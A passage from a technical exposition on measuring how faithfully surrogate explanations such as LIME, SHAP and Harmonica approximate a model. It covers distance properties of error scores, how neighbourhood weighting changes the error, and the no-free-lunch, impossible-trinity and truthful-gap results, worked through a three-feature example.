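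A valid loss of zero does not guarantee that the method has found f. For that guarantee, Han and colleagues also require that f belong to the readable class and that the perturbations cover the entire input domain. For linear functions on strings, the n + 1 strings at radius 1 are enough. If f is non-linear, the one-flip surrogate has a valid loss of zero at radius 1 but differs from f.

### Related scores that are not distances

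Small changes to the formula can break the conditions that interpretation error meets. The table lists some scores that people use instead, or that closely resemble it.

| Score | Zero exactly when f = g on the support | Symmetric | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation error, p ≥ 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Interpretation error, p < 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Squared error (p = 2, no root) | yes | yes | only with a factor of 2 |
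| Share of inputs where f ≠ g | yes | yes | yes |
| Share of inputs with a gap of at least 0.1 | no | yes | no |
| 1 − R² | yes | no | no |
| Cross-entropy | no | no | no |

The squared error matters most in practice, since infidelity and neighborhood-fidelity are both squared errors. It violates the triangle inequality for the three surrogates of the running example. Under the uniform measure, the squared error is 0.030 between the linear-part and Shapley surrogates and 0.061 between the Shapley and one-flip surrogates. The triangle inequality would limit the squared error between the linear-part and one-flip surrogates to 0.091, but it is 0.150. The slopes of the Shapley surrogate lie exactly halfway between those of the other two, and doubling a difference quadruples its square. Taking square roots gives distances of 0.173, 0.247 and 0.388, which satisfy the inequality.

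The p-th power of an L_p distance still satisfies a relaxed triangle inequality. *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy* (2014) derives it by writing a difference as twice the mean of two others and applying convexity. For p = 2, the squared error between two functions is at most twice the sum of their squared errors from any third function.

This factor can weaken a guarantee. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) bounds how much a model's error can grow when the inputs come from a new distribution. One term in the bound is (α² − 1) times the error on the original distribution, where α is the factor in the triangle inequality. The term is zero if the loss satisfies the true triangle inequality, since then α = 1. For squared loss, α = 2, so the term is three times the original error even if the two distributions are identical.

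Zhang and colleagues omit the factor of 2 in a proof about Harmonica, their algorithm for fitting a surrogate made of chosen Fourier terms. They split f into a part with large coefficients and a remainder. They bound both the squared error between the large part and the fitted surrogate and the average square of the remainder by ε/2, then add the two bounds "by triangle inequality" to get ε. The squared errors would add exactly if the remainder shared no Fourier terms with the difference between the large part and the surrogate, but the surrogate may contain terms that belong to the remainder. Including the factor of 2 gives 2ε. The theorem still holds, because a constant factor in ε changes the required number of samples only by a constant factor, and the proof already makes this kind of adjustment elsewhere.

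For powers below 1, by contrast, taking the root breaks the triangle inequality. Take two inputs with equal weight and p = 1/2, and let f be 0 on both, h be 1 on one of them and 0 on the other, and g be 1 on both. The errors between f and h and between h and g are (1/2)² = 1/4 each, but the error between f and g is 1. Without the root, the distances would be 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and the inequality would hold. The appendix in which Zhang and colleagues define their norm allows any p > 0, which is too broad, although their experiments with the formula use only p = 1 and p = 2.

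Their L⁰ score fails for a different reason. Suppose that h exceeds f by 0.06 everywhere and g exceeds h by another 0.06. Neither gap reaches the threshold of 0.1, so L⁰ is 0 both for f and h and for h and g. But the gap between f and g is 0.12, so their L⁰ is 1. A user who replaced a model with a close copy, and then the copy with a close surrogate, could get a perfect score at each step and still end up with a surrogate that is off by more than the threshold on every input. Testing each step with half the threshold prevents this, since two gaps below 0.05 can't add up to 0.1.

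Unlike the thresholded version, the share of inputs where f ≠ g obeys the triangle inequality, because if f and g differ at an input, any third function h must differ from at least one of them there. Neither version is a norm, although the tables of experimental results label the thresholded version "L⁰ norm". Doubling a function must double its norm, but it doesn't change the number of non-zero values.

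R² is not symmetric. It divides by the variance of the model being explained, so exchanging the two functions changes the denominator. For f and its linear part, R² is 0.828 when f is the model and 0.792 when f is the surrogate. To reason about distances, a reader can recover the p = 2 error by multiplying √(1 − R²) by the standard deviation of the model's output, if the evaluation reports that standard deviation.

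Cross-entropy, a common loss for models that output probabilities, fails every test in the table. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) contrasts it with the L1 distance, which does obey the triangle inequality. Cross-entropy can be above zero even when the surrogate is perfect. For example, it equals 0.693 if f and g both output 0.5. Han and colleagues name it as an example of a loss, but it meets their validity condition only if the model's outputs are all 0 or 1.

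Subtracting the value that a perfect surrogate would get turns cross-entropy into the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is valid in their sense but still isn't a distance. It isn't symmetric, since the divergence from 0.5 to 0.9 is 0.511 and from 0.9 to 0.5 it is 0.368. It also violates the triangle inequality, since the divergences from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 0.7 to 0.9 add up to 0.087 + 0.154 = 0.241, less than half the divergence from 0.5 to 0.9.

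### Two explanations, two neighbourhoods

The conditions can also fail when the formula stays the same but μ changes between calculations. This is normal practice, since each explained input has its own neighbourhood.

The one-flip surrogate of the running example belongs to the input (1, 1, 1). The same construction at (−1, −1, −1), where all features are absent, gives

g(x) = 0.1762 + 0.5333x₁ + 0.0095x₂ + 0.2262x₃

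This surrogate matches f at (−1, −1, −1) and at the three strings with exactly one feature present. The two neighbourhoods split the eight strings into halves, and each surrogate has an error of 0 on its own half. If errors from different neighbourhoods obeyed a triangle inequality, the distance between the surrogates would have to be 0 + 0 = 0. On the half around (1, 1, 1), they compare as follows:

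| Input | f, and the surrogate built at (1, 1, 1) | Surrogate built at (−1, −1, −1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.240 | 0.945 | 0.705 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | −0.693 | −0.121 | 0.571 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 1.593 | 0.926 | 0.667 |
| (1, 1, −1) | −0.307 | 0.493 | 0.800 |

For p = 2 and equal weights, the distance between them is 0.691. It is the same on the other half, where the gaps have the same sizes in mirror image. For comparison, the standard deviation of f over all eight strings is 0.715.

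Using one measure throughout removes the contradiction. On the half around (1, 1, 1), the surrogate built there has an error of 0 and the other has an error of 0.691. Over all eight strings, each has an error of 0.488, and the distance between them is 0.691, which is less than the sum of their errors, 0.977.

The surrogates differ mainly in their coefficient for feature 2, which is −0.676 in one and 0.010 in the other, so it appears to be the most important feature in one explanation and irrelevant in the other. Each surrogate is accurate in its own neighbourhood. Removing feature 2 from (1, 1, 1) raises the output by 1.352, while adding it to (−1, −1, −1) raises the output by 0.019. Han and colleagues likewise trace disagreements between explanation methods to the different neighbourhoods and losses the methods use to approximate the model. Conflicting explanations of one prediction may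 therefore each be accurate for its own neighbourhood and loss.

It is sometimes possible to carry an error from one measure to another. Suppose that μ never gives an input more than c times the weight that another measure ν gives it. Then every term in the average grows by at most a factor of c, and

Iₚ,μ(f, g) ≤ c^(1/p) Iₚ,ν(f, g)

Going from all eight strings to the half around (1, 1, 1) doubles the weight of each remaining string, so c = 2, and an error at p = 2 can grow by at most a factor of √2. The error of the surrogate built at (−1, −1, −1) grows by this full factor, from 0.488 to 0.691, because all of it lies in that half. No finite c exists for going from one half to the other, because the new measure gives weight to strings that had none, so an error of zero on one half puts no bound on the error on the other.

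*Multiple Source Adaptation and the Renyi Divergence* (2012) gives a more flexible bound of this type for models trained on several data sources. It replaces c with a Rényi divergence, which allows a few inputs to gain a lot of weight as long as the average gain is modest. The bound also requires a cap on the loss. If the loss satisfies only a relaxed triangle inequality, the factor in that inequality multiplies the whole bound.

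### Adding and comparing errors

Errors that share the same μ and the same p, with p at least 1, satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose an engineer compresses a network f into a smaller network h with an error of 0.05, and then explains h by a surrogate g with an error of 0.10. The error of g as an explanation of f is then at most 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 and at least 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05.

If the two errors use different values of p, their sum still bounds the total error at the smaller p, because the error never falls as p rises. For example, if one error is 0.05 at p = 1 and the other is 0.10 at p = 2, the total is at most 0.15 at p = 1, but it has no bound at p = 2 because the average gap can be small even when a few gaps are very large.

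The triangle inequality also makes it possible to test explanations without querying the model. If two surrogates are a distance D apart, their errors must add up to at least D, so at least one of them has an error of D/2 or more, though the bound does not show which. The linear-part and one-flip surrogates are 0.388 apart under the uniform measure, so at least one must have an error of 0.194 or more. The actual errors are 0.297 and 0.488. An auditor who has two conflicting explanations of a bank's decision, but no access to the bank's model, could still calculate this bound. Both surrogates must be functions of the same features, with the same meaning of "removed", and the auditor must use the same measure for both.

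Comparing lists of weights is a common shortcut for comparing surrogates. Han and colleagues do this in their experiments using the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between weights) and the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two lists. For linear surrogates on strings of +1 and −1, with equal constant terms, the L1 distance equals the largest gap between the two functions over all strings. For the surrogates built at (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1) it is 0.067 + 0.686 + 0.048 = 0.800, and they differ by this much at (1, 1, −1). The cosine distance does not measure the gap between the functions, since it is zero between a surrogate and another with weights ten times as large, even though their predictions may be far apart.

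If μ is an equal mixture of k neighbourhood distributions, the p-th power of a surrogate's error under μ is the average of the p-th powers of its errors in the k neighbourhoods. For example, the surrogate built at (1, 1, 1) has errors of 0 and 0.691 on the two halves of the eight strings. The average of their squares is 0.238, so the error over all eight strings is the square root of that, 0.488. Averaging the two errors directly would give 0.345, which is too low.

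This rule requires the same surrogate in every neighbourhood, whereas evaluations of local explanation methods usually build a new surrogate for each input and then average the errors. In the running example, using each one-flip surrogate on its own half gives an average error of zero, and the two together reproduce f on every string. But a user who receives only one explanation has only one of these surrogates, which does not reproduce f on every string by itself.

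## How does the choice of neighbourhood change the error?

Take the three surrogates of the running example and give equal weight to every string within a chosen radius of (1, 1, 1). Their errors at p = 2 are as follows:

| Radius | Strings included | Linear-part | Shapley | One-flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.297 | 0.173 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.310 | 0.342 | 0.449 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.297 | 0.344 | 0.488 |

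The ranking reverses when the radius increases from 1 to 2, although the functions stay the same. The larger neighbourhood adds the strings with two features removed. The one-flip surrogate gets these strings wrong because it has no interaction terms.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with real classifiers. Their algorithm Harmonica normally samples from all the variants of an input. A version that sampled only within radius 4 had a lower error near the input and a higher error far from it.

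### Where the weight lies

A uniform neighbourhood puts most of its weight at its outer edge. Suppose a method divides a photograph into 16 patches. One variant has no patches removed, 16 have one removed, 120 have two, 560 have three and 1,820 have four. A neighbourhood of radius 4 therefore contains 2,517 variants, of which 1,820 (72%) lack exactly four patches, while the original photograph has 0.04% of the weight. A surrogate could be badly wrong about every single-patch removal and still have a low error at this radius.

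Letting the weight decay with distance avoids a sharp edge to the neighbourhood. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) weight each variant of the input in proportion to e^(−σh), where h is the number of flipped features and σ is a parameter set by the user. At σ = 0 all variants count equally, and at σ = 1 each further flip multiplies the weight by 0.37. This is equivalent to sampling variants by flipping each feature independently with probability 1/(1 + e^σ), which is 27% at σ = 1.

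LIME's weights also decay with distance from the original. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, write them as exp(−d²/(2ν²)), where d is that distance and ν is the kernel width. If we code a kept feature as 1 and a removed one as 0, d² is the number of removed features, so the kernel belongs to the same family, with σ = 1/(2ν²).

The default width is large. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, give it as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. For 16 features this makes ν = 3, and each removal lowers the weight by only 5%. A variant with everything removed keeps 41% of the original's weight, however many features there are. Garreau and von Luxburg give an even larger default, 0.75 times the number of features. (Other distances, such as the cosine distance for text, lead to different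 decay.)

KernelSHAP, the regression form of SHAP, uses the Shapley kernel. With n features, a string that keeps k of them has weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of strings that keep exactly k features. The formula divides by zero at k = 0 and k = n, which in practice forces the surrogate to match f when all features are absent and when all are present. Between these extremes the kernel is symmetric, so a string with one feature left counts as much as a string with one feature removed. As Koriche and colleagues point out, the purpose of these weights is to make the regression return Shapley values, not to make the surrogate accurate near the input. In the running example, with −1 for absent features, the kernel produces the linear part lowered by 0.176. This function is exact at both extremes, but its error at radius 1 is 0.345, higher than that of any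 surrogate in the table above.

For 16 features, the neighbourhoods compare as follows. The Shapley row leaves out the two strings with infinite weight.

| Neighbourhood | Average number removed | Weight on at most one removed | Weight on more than half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, radius 4 | 3.7 | 0.7% | 0% |
| Uniform, all strings | 8.0 | 0.03% | 40% |
| Exponential decay, σ = 1 | 4.3 | 4.6% | 1.2% |
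| LIME's kernel, ν = 3 | 7.8 | 0.04% | 36% |
| Shapley kernel | 8.0 | 16% | 48% |

At its default width, LIME's kernel weights all the strings almost equally, even though LIME is supposed to give local explanations.

When the features are numbers, a method can add Gaussian noise to them instead of removing them. The noisy copies again crowd around one distance from the original. If the noise has standard deviation s in each of 16 features, that distance is about 4s, and only about one copy in a thousand lies within 2s.

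### One family, three surrogates

Under exponentially decaying weights, each surrogate of the running example is the best of the three for some range of σ. The table shows their errors at p = 2, with the lowest in bold:

| σ | Weight kept per flip | Linear-part | Shapley | One-flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | **0.297** | 0.344 | 0.488 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.276 | **0.238** | 0.290 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.235 | 0.141 | **0.136** |

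The Shapley surrogate overtakes the linear part at σ = 0.53, and the one-flip surrogate overtakes both at σ = 1.86.

We can also work out which linear function is best for each σ. Let m be the average value of each xᵢ, which is 0 at σ = 0 and approaches 1 as σ grows. Any product of two features can be rewritten as

xᵢxⱼ = m xᵢ + m xⱼ − m² + (xᵢ − m)(xⱼ − m)

Because the features flip independently, the last term is uncorrelated with every linear function. A least-squares fit therefore drops it and keeps the rest. For feature 2, the two products −x₁x₂/5 and −x₂x₃/7 add −0.343m to the original coefficient of −0.333. The best coefficient is thus −0.333 at m = 0, −0.505 at m = 1/2, and close to −0.676 when m is close to 1. These are the coefficients of the linear-part, Shapley and one-flip surrogates, and the coefficients of the other two features agree in the same way. (The constants agree too,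 except that the best fit at m = 1/2 has a constant of 0.044 and the Shapley surrogate has none.)

So the three accounts of how much feature 2 matters are all least-squares solutions, for features that flip with probability 1/2, 1/4 and almost 0. LIME's default width for three features gives m = 0.147, which gives a coefficient of −0.384 if we ignore LIME's penalty on large weights. This coefficient is closer to the linear part than to the other two accounts.

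The lowest error any linear surrogate can reach also depends on m. It equals 0.297 × (1 − m²), which is 0.297 under uniform weights, 0.223 at m = 1/2, and nearly 0 in a very tight neighbourhood. A low error may therefore be due more to a small neighbourhood than to a good surrogate.

### Eight methods as best fits

Han and colleagues show that five other popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion, each fit a linear function by minimising a loss over a neighbourhood. Four of the five use gradients, the slopes of f with respect to each feature.

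| Method | Inputs considered | What the linear function has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Original plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Original plus Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| Vanilla Gradients | The same, as the noise shrinks to zero | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Points on the line from zero to the original | Slopes |
| Gradient × Input | The same line, shortened towards the original | Slopes |
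| LIME | Random removals, exponential kernel | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random removals, Shapley kernel | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature removed at a time | Changes in output |

SmoothGrad finds the linear function whose slopes w have the smallest average squared distance from the slopes of f at the noisy inputs. Because a linear function has the same slopes everywhere, the best w is the average of the slopes of f, which is what SmoothGrad computes. C-LIME fits outputs instead, but for Gaussian noise, as the number of samples grows, the two fits converge to the same weights.

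DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not fit the scheme. They depend on how a network is built, so they can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function f. A method that approximates f would give both networks the same explanation.

Han and colleagues ran three experiments on two datasets, one on life expectancy in 193 countries (20 features) and one on home-equity loans (24 features). On each dataset they trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, and they explained predictions for 100 randomly chosen test inputs.

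The first experiment compared standard implementations of seven methods with direct minimisation of the corresponding losses. The explanations were most similar where they should be the same in theory. They also fell into two clusters, one from SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients and the other from LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input.

In the second, the model was itself linear, so a surrogate could in principle equal it. SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients recovered the model's weights, while the other five methods recovered each weight multiplied by the value of its feature. If a model prices flats at €2,000 per square metre, then for a flat of 50 square metres SmoothGrad would give 2,000 and the other five methods would give 100,000, the amount the price falls when the area is set to zero. Han and colleagues count only the first answer as recovering the model,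 but the second is exact for a user who asks what happens when a feature is removed.

The third experiment tested how well each method identifies unimportant features. Han and colleagues altered the features that an explanation ranked lowest and recorded how much the model's output changed. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best. Tests on the top-ranked features gave consistent results. This is good evidence that the choice of test can decide which method does best. But like comprehensiveness, the test uses only the ranking of the features, so it doesn't measure interpretation error.

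### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues present the third experiment as an illustration of a theorem, which concerns the distance between f and a readable class G. To find this distance, take the largest loss of each readable function over all inputs, and choose the function for which it is smallest:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over x of the loss between f and g at x ]

If a surrogate g* from G has a loss of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood of the input, then by the theorem its largest loss in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G).

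To prove it, find the input where g* has its largest loss, and call it x_adv. Define the new neighbourhood by drawing points uniformly from the straight line between the original input and x_adv. This neighbourhood includes x_adv, so the largest loss within it is the largest loss of g* anywhere. By the definition of d(f, G), no readable function has a largest loss below d(f, G), and g* is readable. (Between two strings of +1 and −1 there are no intermediate points, but the two endpoints are enough for the argument.)

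In the running example, with |f − g| as the loss, d(f, G) is 0.367, and each of the three surrogates differs from f by more than that at some input.

The result is weaker than its name suggests, because it bounds the largest loss and not the average. Suppose that f has 20 features and equals a linear function g at every string except one, where f is higher by 1. Even the linear function that minimises the largest gap from f has a gap of 0.475 at some string, so d(f, G) = 0.475. The theorem then guarantees a neighbourhood where g has a gap of at least 0.475, and the set of all 1,048,576 strings is one such neighbourhood. But the error of g over that set is only 0.001 at p = 2. For the average to be large, a neighbourhood would have to put much of its weight on the string where f and g differ, which may be far from the input.

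The proof also doesn't use ε. It applies however well the surrogate fits the first neighbourhood, so it doesn't show that improving the fit in one neighbourhood reduces accuracy in another. The running example has this trade-off, because the best linear function changes with σ.

If f is readable, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem is vacuous. Han and colleagues point this out, and note that one explanation can then be optimal in many neighbourhoods.

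They also conclude that no explanation is universally best. This does not quite follow from the theorem, because a surrogate with a large loss in some neighbourhood could still be the best one available there. A simpler argument works if the readable class includes constant functions. At any single input, some constant function has zero loss. A surrogate that was best in every neighbourhood, including those with only one input, would therefore need zero loss at every input, which would make it equal to f.

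### Early work on locality in LIME

Researchers had already noticed problems with LIME's neighbourhood. Garreau and von Luxburg analysed the version of LIME for tables of numbers. This version divides the range of each feature into four bins and draws random inputs. For each feature, it records whether the random value falls into the same bin as the value in the input being explained. Then it fits a weighted linear function of these yes-or-no answers to the model's outputs.

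One test used the function f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that have no effect. At a neighbourhood width of ν = 1, LIME gave the first two features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although f depends on both equally strongly. At ν = 0.53, the second coefficient fell to zero but the first did not. A user seeing this explanation would conclude that the second feature was irrelevant.

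For a linear f, a feature's coefficient is its slope in f times the difference between the feature's weighted average inside the original's bin and its weighted average outside that bin. If the bin is in the middle of the range, there are values on both sides of it, and the two averages can be equal at one particular neighbourhood width ν, which makes the coefficient zero. For example, if a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its original value of 0.5 falls in the bin from 0 to 0.674, its coefficient is zero at ν = 0.69.

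This result applies when LIME measures distance between the actual values, as Garreau and von Luxburg assumed in their analysis. They say the default implementation measures distance between the yes-or-no answers instead, and they expected it to behave the same way. For a linear f it behaves differently, because the feature then contributes one weight for all values inside a bin and another for all values outside it. Changing the width therefore leaves both averages unchanged and cannot make the coefficient zero. For a non-linear f the width does matter, as the coefficient of feature 2 in the running example shows.

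Garreau and von Luxburg also describe what happens at extreme widths. When the width is very large, LIME fits a simple function to the whole of f. When it is very small, only samples that share every bin with the original affect the fit, so the best fit is a constant, which gives no information about any feature.

Laugel and colleagues argued that adjusting the width is not enough. They trained a random forest on two interleaving half-moons of points and used LIME to explain its predictions in three places. The forest's decision boundary, where its output switches from one class to the other, ran in a different direction near each place, but LIME's linear boundaries all had similar slopes and followed the overall shape of the data.

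Their alternative moves the centre of the neighbourhood. It searches in growing spheres around the input until it finds a point that the model puts in the other class, then samples uniformly around that point. They move the centre because a classifier often gives the same output everywhere near an input. If f returns only a class label, a constant surrogate has zero error in such a region but does not show what would change the decision.

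To compare the methods, they measured how well each surrogate reproduced the forest's classes in a small ball around the original input. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Sampling near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
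| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the width nearly eliminated the gap on the half-moons but reduced it little on the four real datasets. The scores support sampling near the boundary for users who care about the class. They are weaker evidence about interpretation error, because AUC depends on the order of the surrogate's outputs and not on how far they are from the model's. Poyiadzi and colleagues add that this method does not specify how large the sampling region should be, and that one point may not capture a boundary that runs in several directions.

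### Who should choose the neighbourhood?

Poyiadzi and colleagues compared the neighbourhoods of six surrogate methods and found no shared definition of "local". Besides LIME, KernelSHAP and sampling near the boundary, they included a method that replaces some of the input's feature values with values from the dataset, one that uses a genetic algorithm to find inputs on both sides of the boundary, and one that first looks for the few directions in which the data vary near the input.

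They argue that the choice of neighbourhood should start from what the user needs to know. A customer whose loan application was refused may want to know how it differs from similar applications that succeeded, while a regulator examining the same model may be looking for discrimination. For the customer, a suitable μ might cover small changes to the few features that can realistically change, such as income or existing debt. The regulator might instead need to vary a protected characteristic across many combinations of the other features. A surrogate with a low error for one purpose may have a high error for the other.

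Han and colleagues recommend methods based on added noise for continuous features and methods based on removal for binary ones. Within each group, they say the choice of neighbourhood depends on the context.

The person who makes the explanation often chooses the neighbourhood too, and may have an interest in the result. In the running example, a developer could make any of the three surrogates look best by picking σ = 0, 1 or 2. Fixing the neighbourhood before comparing surrogates prevents this. Reporting the error at several radii, as Zhang and colleagues do, also helps, because readers can look up the error at the radius that matches their question.

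### Unrealistic variants

Many inputs in a neighbourhood would never occur in practice. Zhang and colleagues mask whole sentences in long film reviews to avoid meaningless fragments. This makes the variants more natural but the explanation coarser, because individual words get no weights.

For photographs, the error depends heavily on the baseline. LIME's error at p = 2 over all variants was 0.252 when Zhang and colleagues replaced removed patches with the average pixel value, and 0.039 when they used a blurred version of the photograph. The lower figure doesn't mean that LIME explained the network better, because the blur probably changes the network's output less, which leaves less for a surrogate to get wrong. The baseline also affected which method had the lowest error. At radius 1, a version of Harmonica had a slightly lower error than SHAP with average pixels (0.101 against 0.102) and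 a slightly higher error with the blur (0.020 against 0.018).

In a table of numbers, a feature can change by a little or a lot. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues point out in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* that LIME's version for tables weights each variant by how many features stay in their bins and ignores how far the others move. If the original input is (1, 1, 1), it can give (1, 1, 10000) more weight than (1, 2, 2). It also draws each feature independently, so it can combine values that never occur together.

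Their remedy for SHAP is to draw replacement values mostly from near the original input instead of from the whole dataset. They illustrate it with a function that returns x₃ if x₁ or x₂ is above 1, and 0 otherwise, at an input where all three features equal 1.001. Ordinary SHAP gives the features weights of 0.090, 0.090 and 0.819. With nearby replacements, the weights become 0.063, 0.074 and 0.079. Feature 3 loses most of its weight because its nearby values are almost the same as the original. The ordinary weights describe large changes to the input and the new weights describe small ones, so neither set is wrong.

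Limiting a neighbourhood to realistic variants can make it impossible to separate the effects of individual features. Suppose that features 1 and 2 of the running example always occur together, so that the only realistic strings are the four with x₁ = x₂. The best linear surrogate has an error of 0.024 on these strings at p = 2, compared with 0.297 over all eight. But its predictions depend only on the sum of the first two coefficients, which must be 0.167 for the best fit. Coefficients of 0.5 and −0.333 give exactly the same error as 0 and 0.167, so we cannot tell from these strings whether feature 2 lowers or raises the output. To find out, we would need strings with only one of the two features, which the neighbourhood excludes as unrealistic.

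## Can one explanation have a low error everywhere?

The doctor in the insulin example received an explanation for one patient and applied it to another. Zhang and colleagues define two properties that together would make this safe.

A surrogate g is efficient at an input x if g(x) = f(x). Other authors call this local accuracy or completeness. An explanation method is consistent for f if it returns the same surrogate for every input it explains. If a method is consistent and its surrogate is efficient at every input, that surrogate equals f everywhere, so its interpretation error is zero under every measure.

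SHAP is efficient but not consistent. For the input (1, 1, 1) of the running example it returns the Shapley surrogate, in which feature 2 has a coefficient of −0.505. The same formula applied at (−1, −1, −1) gives

g(x) = 0.5167x₁ − 0.1619x₂ + 0.2381x₃

This function is exact at (−1, −1, −1), but the coefficient of feature 2 is less than a third of its earlier size.

Consistency in this sense covers only the 2ⁿ variants of one fixed input. Zhang and colleagues separate it from "universal consistency", where an explanation may also refer to features that the input lacks. For example, an explanation of "I am happy" could mention that the sentence doesn't contain "very", so the speaker is probably not extremely happy. They consider universal consistency harder and do not address it.

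### The impossible trinity

Zhang and colleagues prove that a method cannot always be interpretable, efficient and consistent, where "interpretable" means that it returns only functions from the readable class. They call this the impossible trinity. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Choose a target model f outside the readable class.
2. If the method is consistent, it returns one readable function g for every input.
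3. If it is also efficient at every input, then g(x) = f(x) for every x, so g and f are the same function.
4. But g is readable and f is not, which is a contradiction.

Any two of the three properties are easy to get. A method that returns f itself is efficient and consistent. One that always returns zero is interpretable and consistent. If constants count as readable, a method that returns the constant f(x) for each input x is interpretable and efficient, although its explanations give every feature a weight of zero.

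The proof assumes only that f lies outside the readable class. It doesn't use strings, feature removal or linear functions, so it also applies to decision trees and lists of rules. But it shows only that g differs from f on at least one input, perhaps by no more than a billionth. The no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues does include a size, the distance from f to the readable class.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a way around the theorem. An infinitely large language model, trained to zero loss and perfectly truthful, would explain itself, so f and g would be the same. Such a model would be efficient and consistent, but it is doubtful that it would be interpretable. They argue that it would be because it has perfect knowledge and is truthful, but neither property makes its computation simple enough for a person to follow. If we put f in the readable class anyway, the theorem no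 longer applies, but only because we have changed what "readable" means.

### At how many inputs must they differ?

A second theorem gives a minimum number of disagreements. Let I₀ be the share of strings on which f and g differ at all, and let D₀ be the number of Fourier coefficients in which they differ. Whenever f and g are different functions,

I₀ × D₀ ≥ 1

Zhang and colleagues call this an uncertainty principle, after the rule in physics that a particle's position and momentum cannot both be sharply defined. They take the underlying inequality from earlier work, including *Testing Booleanity and the Uncertainty Principle* (Gur and Tamuz, 2012), which derives it from a result about entropy.

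There is also a direct proof. Let h = f − g, and let M be the largest absolute value of h. Each Fourier coefficient of h is an average of the values of h with some signs changed. Since h is non-zero on only a share I₀ of the strings, no coefficient exceeds I₀ × M in size. At a string where |h| = M, h is the sum of its D₀ non-zero coefficients, some with their signs changed, so M ≤ D₀ × I₀ × M. Dividing by M gives D₀ × I₀ ≥ 1.

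For an example, suppose that f and g agree on seven of the eight strings of three features, and that f is higher by 1 at (1, 1, 1). Then

f(x) − g(x) = (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃)/8

Multiplying this out gives all eight Fourier terms, each with a coefficient of 1/8. So I₀ = 1/8, D₀ = 8, and their product is 1. With 20 features, correcting g at a single string would require changing all 1,048,576 coefficients. If f instead exceeds g by the same constant on every string, the two differ in only one coefficient.

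Two functions that differ in at most k coefficients must therefore differ on at least 1/k of the strings. The linear-part surrogate differs from f in three coefficients, so it must be wrong on at least a third of the strings (it is wrong on all of them). Gur and Tamuz mention decryption hardware that an attacker has altered to give wrong answers on very few inputs. Such an alteration is impossible if the functions involved have few Fourier terms.

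An auditor could use the same fact. If f and g differ in at most 200 coefficients, each random string has at least a 1/200 chance of revealing a difference, so an auditor who tested 600 random strings would have about a 95% chance of finding a difference. But a neural network may have a tiny non-zero coefficient on almost every term, which would make the bound useless. Like the trinity, the bound also doesn't limit the size of the differences.

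Zhang and colleagues describe D₀ as a measure of inconsistency and the theorem as a quantitative version of the trinity. This is hard to accept, because D₀ compares g with f, whereas consistency concerns the surrogates that a method returns for different inputs. A perfectly consistent method can have a large D₀. There is no trade-off at p = 2 under the uniform measure, because the distance between the coefficients equals the interpretation error by Parseval's identity.

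### The truthful gap

To find out how large the error of a readable surrogate must be, we can compare it with the best readable function. Zhang and colleagues do this with the truthful gap. It requires a subspace V, which is a set of functions that contains all sums and multiples of its members, such as the linear functions with a constant term. For a surrogate g in V, the gap is

T(f, g) = I₂(f, g)² − min over v in V of I₂(f, v)²

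Let f* be the function in V that is closest to f. The product of f − f* with any function v in V must average to zero, since otherwise we could bring f* closer to f by adding a small multiple of v. Now split the difference between f and g into two parts:

f − g = (f − f*) + (f* − g)

When we square this and take the average, the cross term vanishes, because f* − g is in V. This leaves

I₂(f, g)² = I₂(f, f*)² + I₂(f*, g)²

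The term I₂(f, f*)² is the same for every surrogate, so no choice of g can reduce it. The remaining term is the truthful gap, the squared distance from g to the best function in V. The two terms add up to the squared error by Pythagoras' theorem, applied to functions instead of points. If V consists of all linear combinations of a set C of Fourier terms, and the measure is uniform, then f* is f without the terms outside C, so the gap is the sum of (f̂_S − ĝ_S)² over the terms in C.

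The surrogates of the running example split as follows when V is the set of linear functions with a constant term:

| Surrogate | Unavoidable part | Truthful gap | Squared error | Error, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-part | 0.088 | 0 | 0.088 | 0.297 |
| Shapley | 0.088 | 0.030 | 0.118 | 0.344 |
| One-flip | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.238 | 0.488 |

Zhang and colleagues call a surrogate truthful if its gap is zero, meaning that everything it conveys is true, even if it leaves something out. The linear-part surrogate is truthful, although it gives the wrong output at all eight inputs. Its coefficient of −1/3 for feature 2 correctly implies that removing the feature raises the output by 0.667 on average over all settings of the other two features. At (1, 1, 1), however, removing it raises the output by 1.352, so a user who applies the coefficient to that input will underestimate the change by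 about half.

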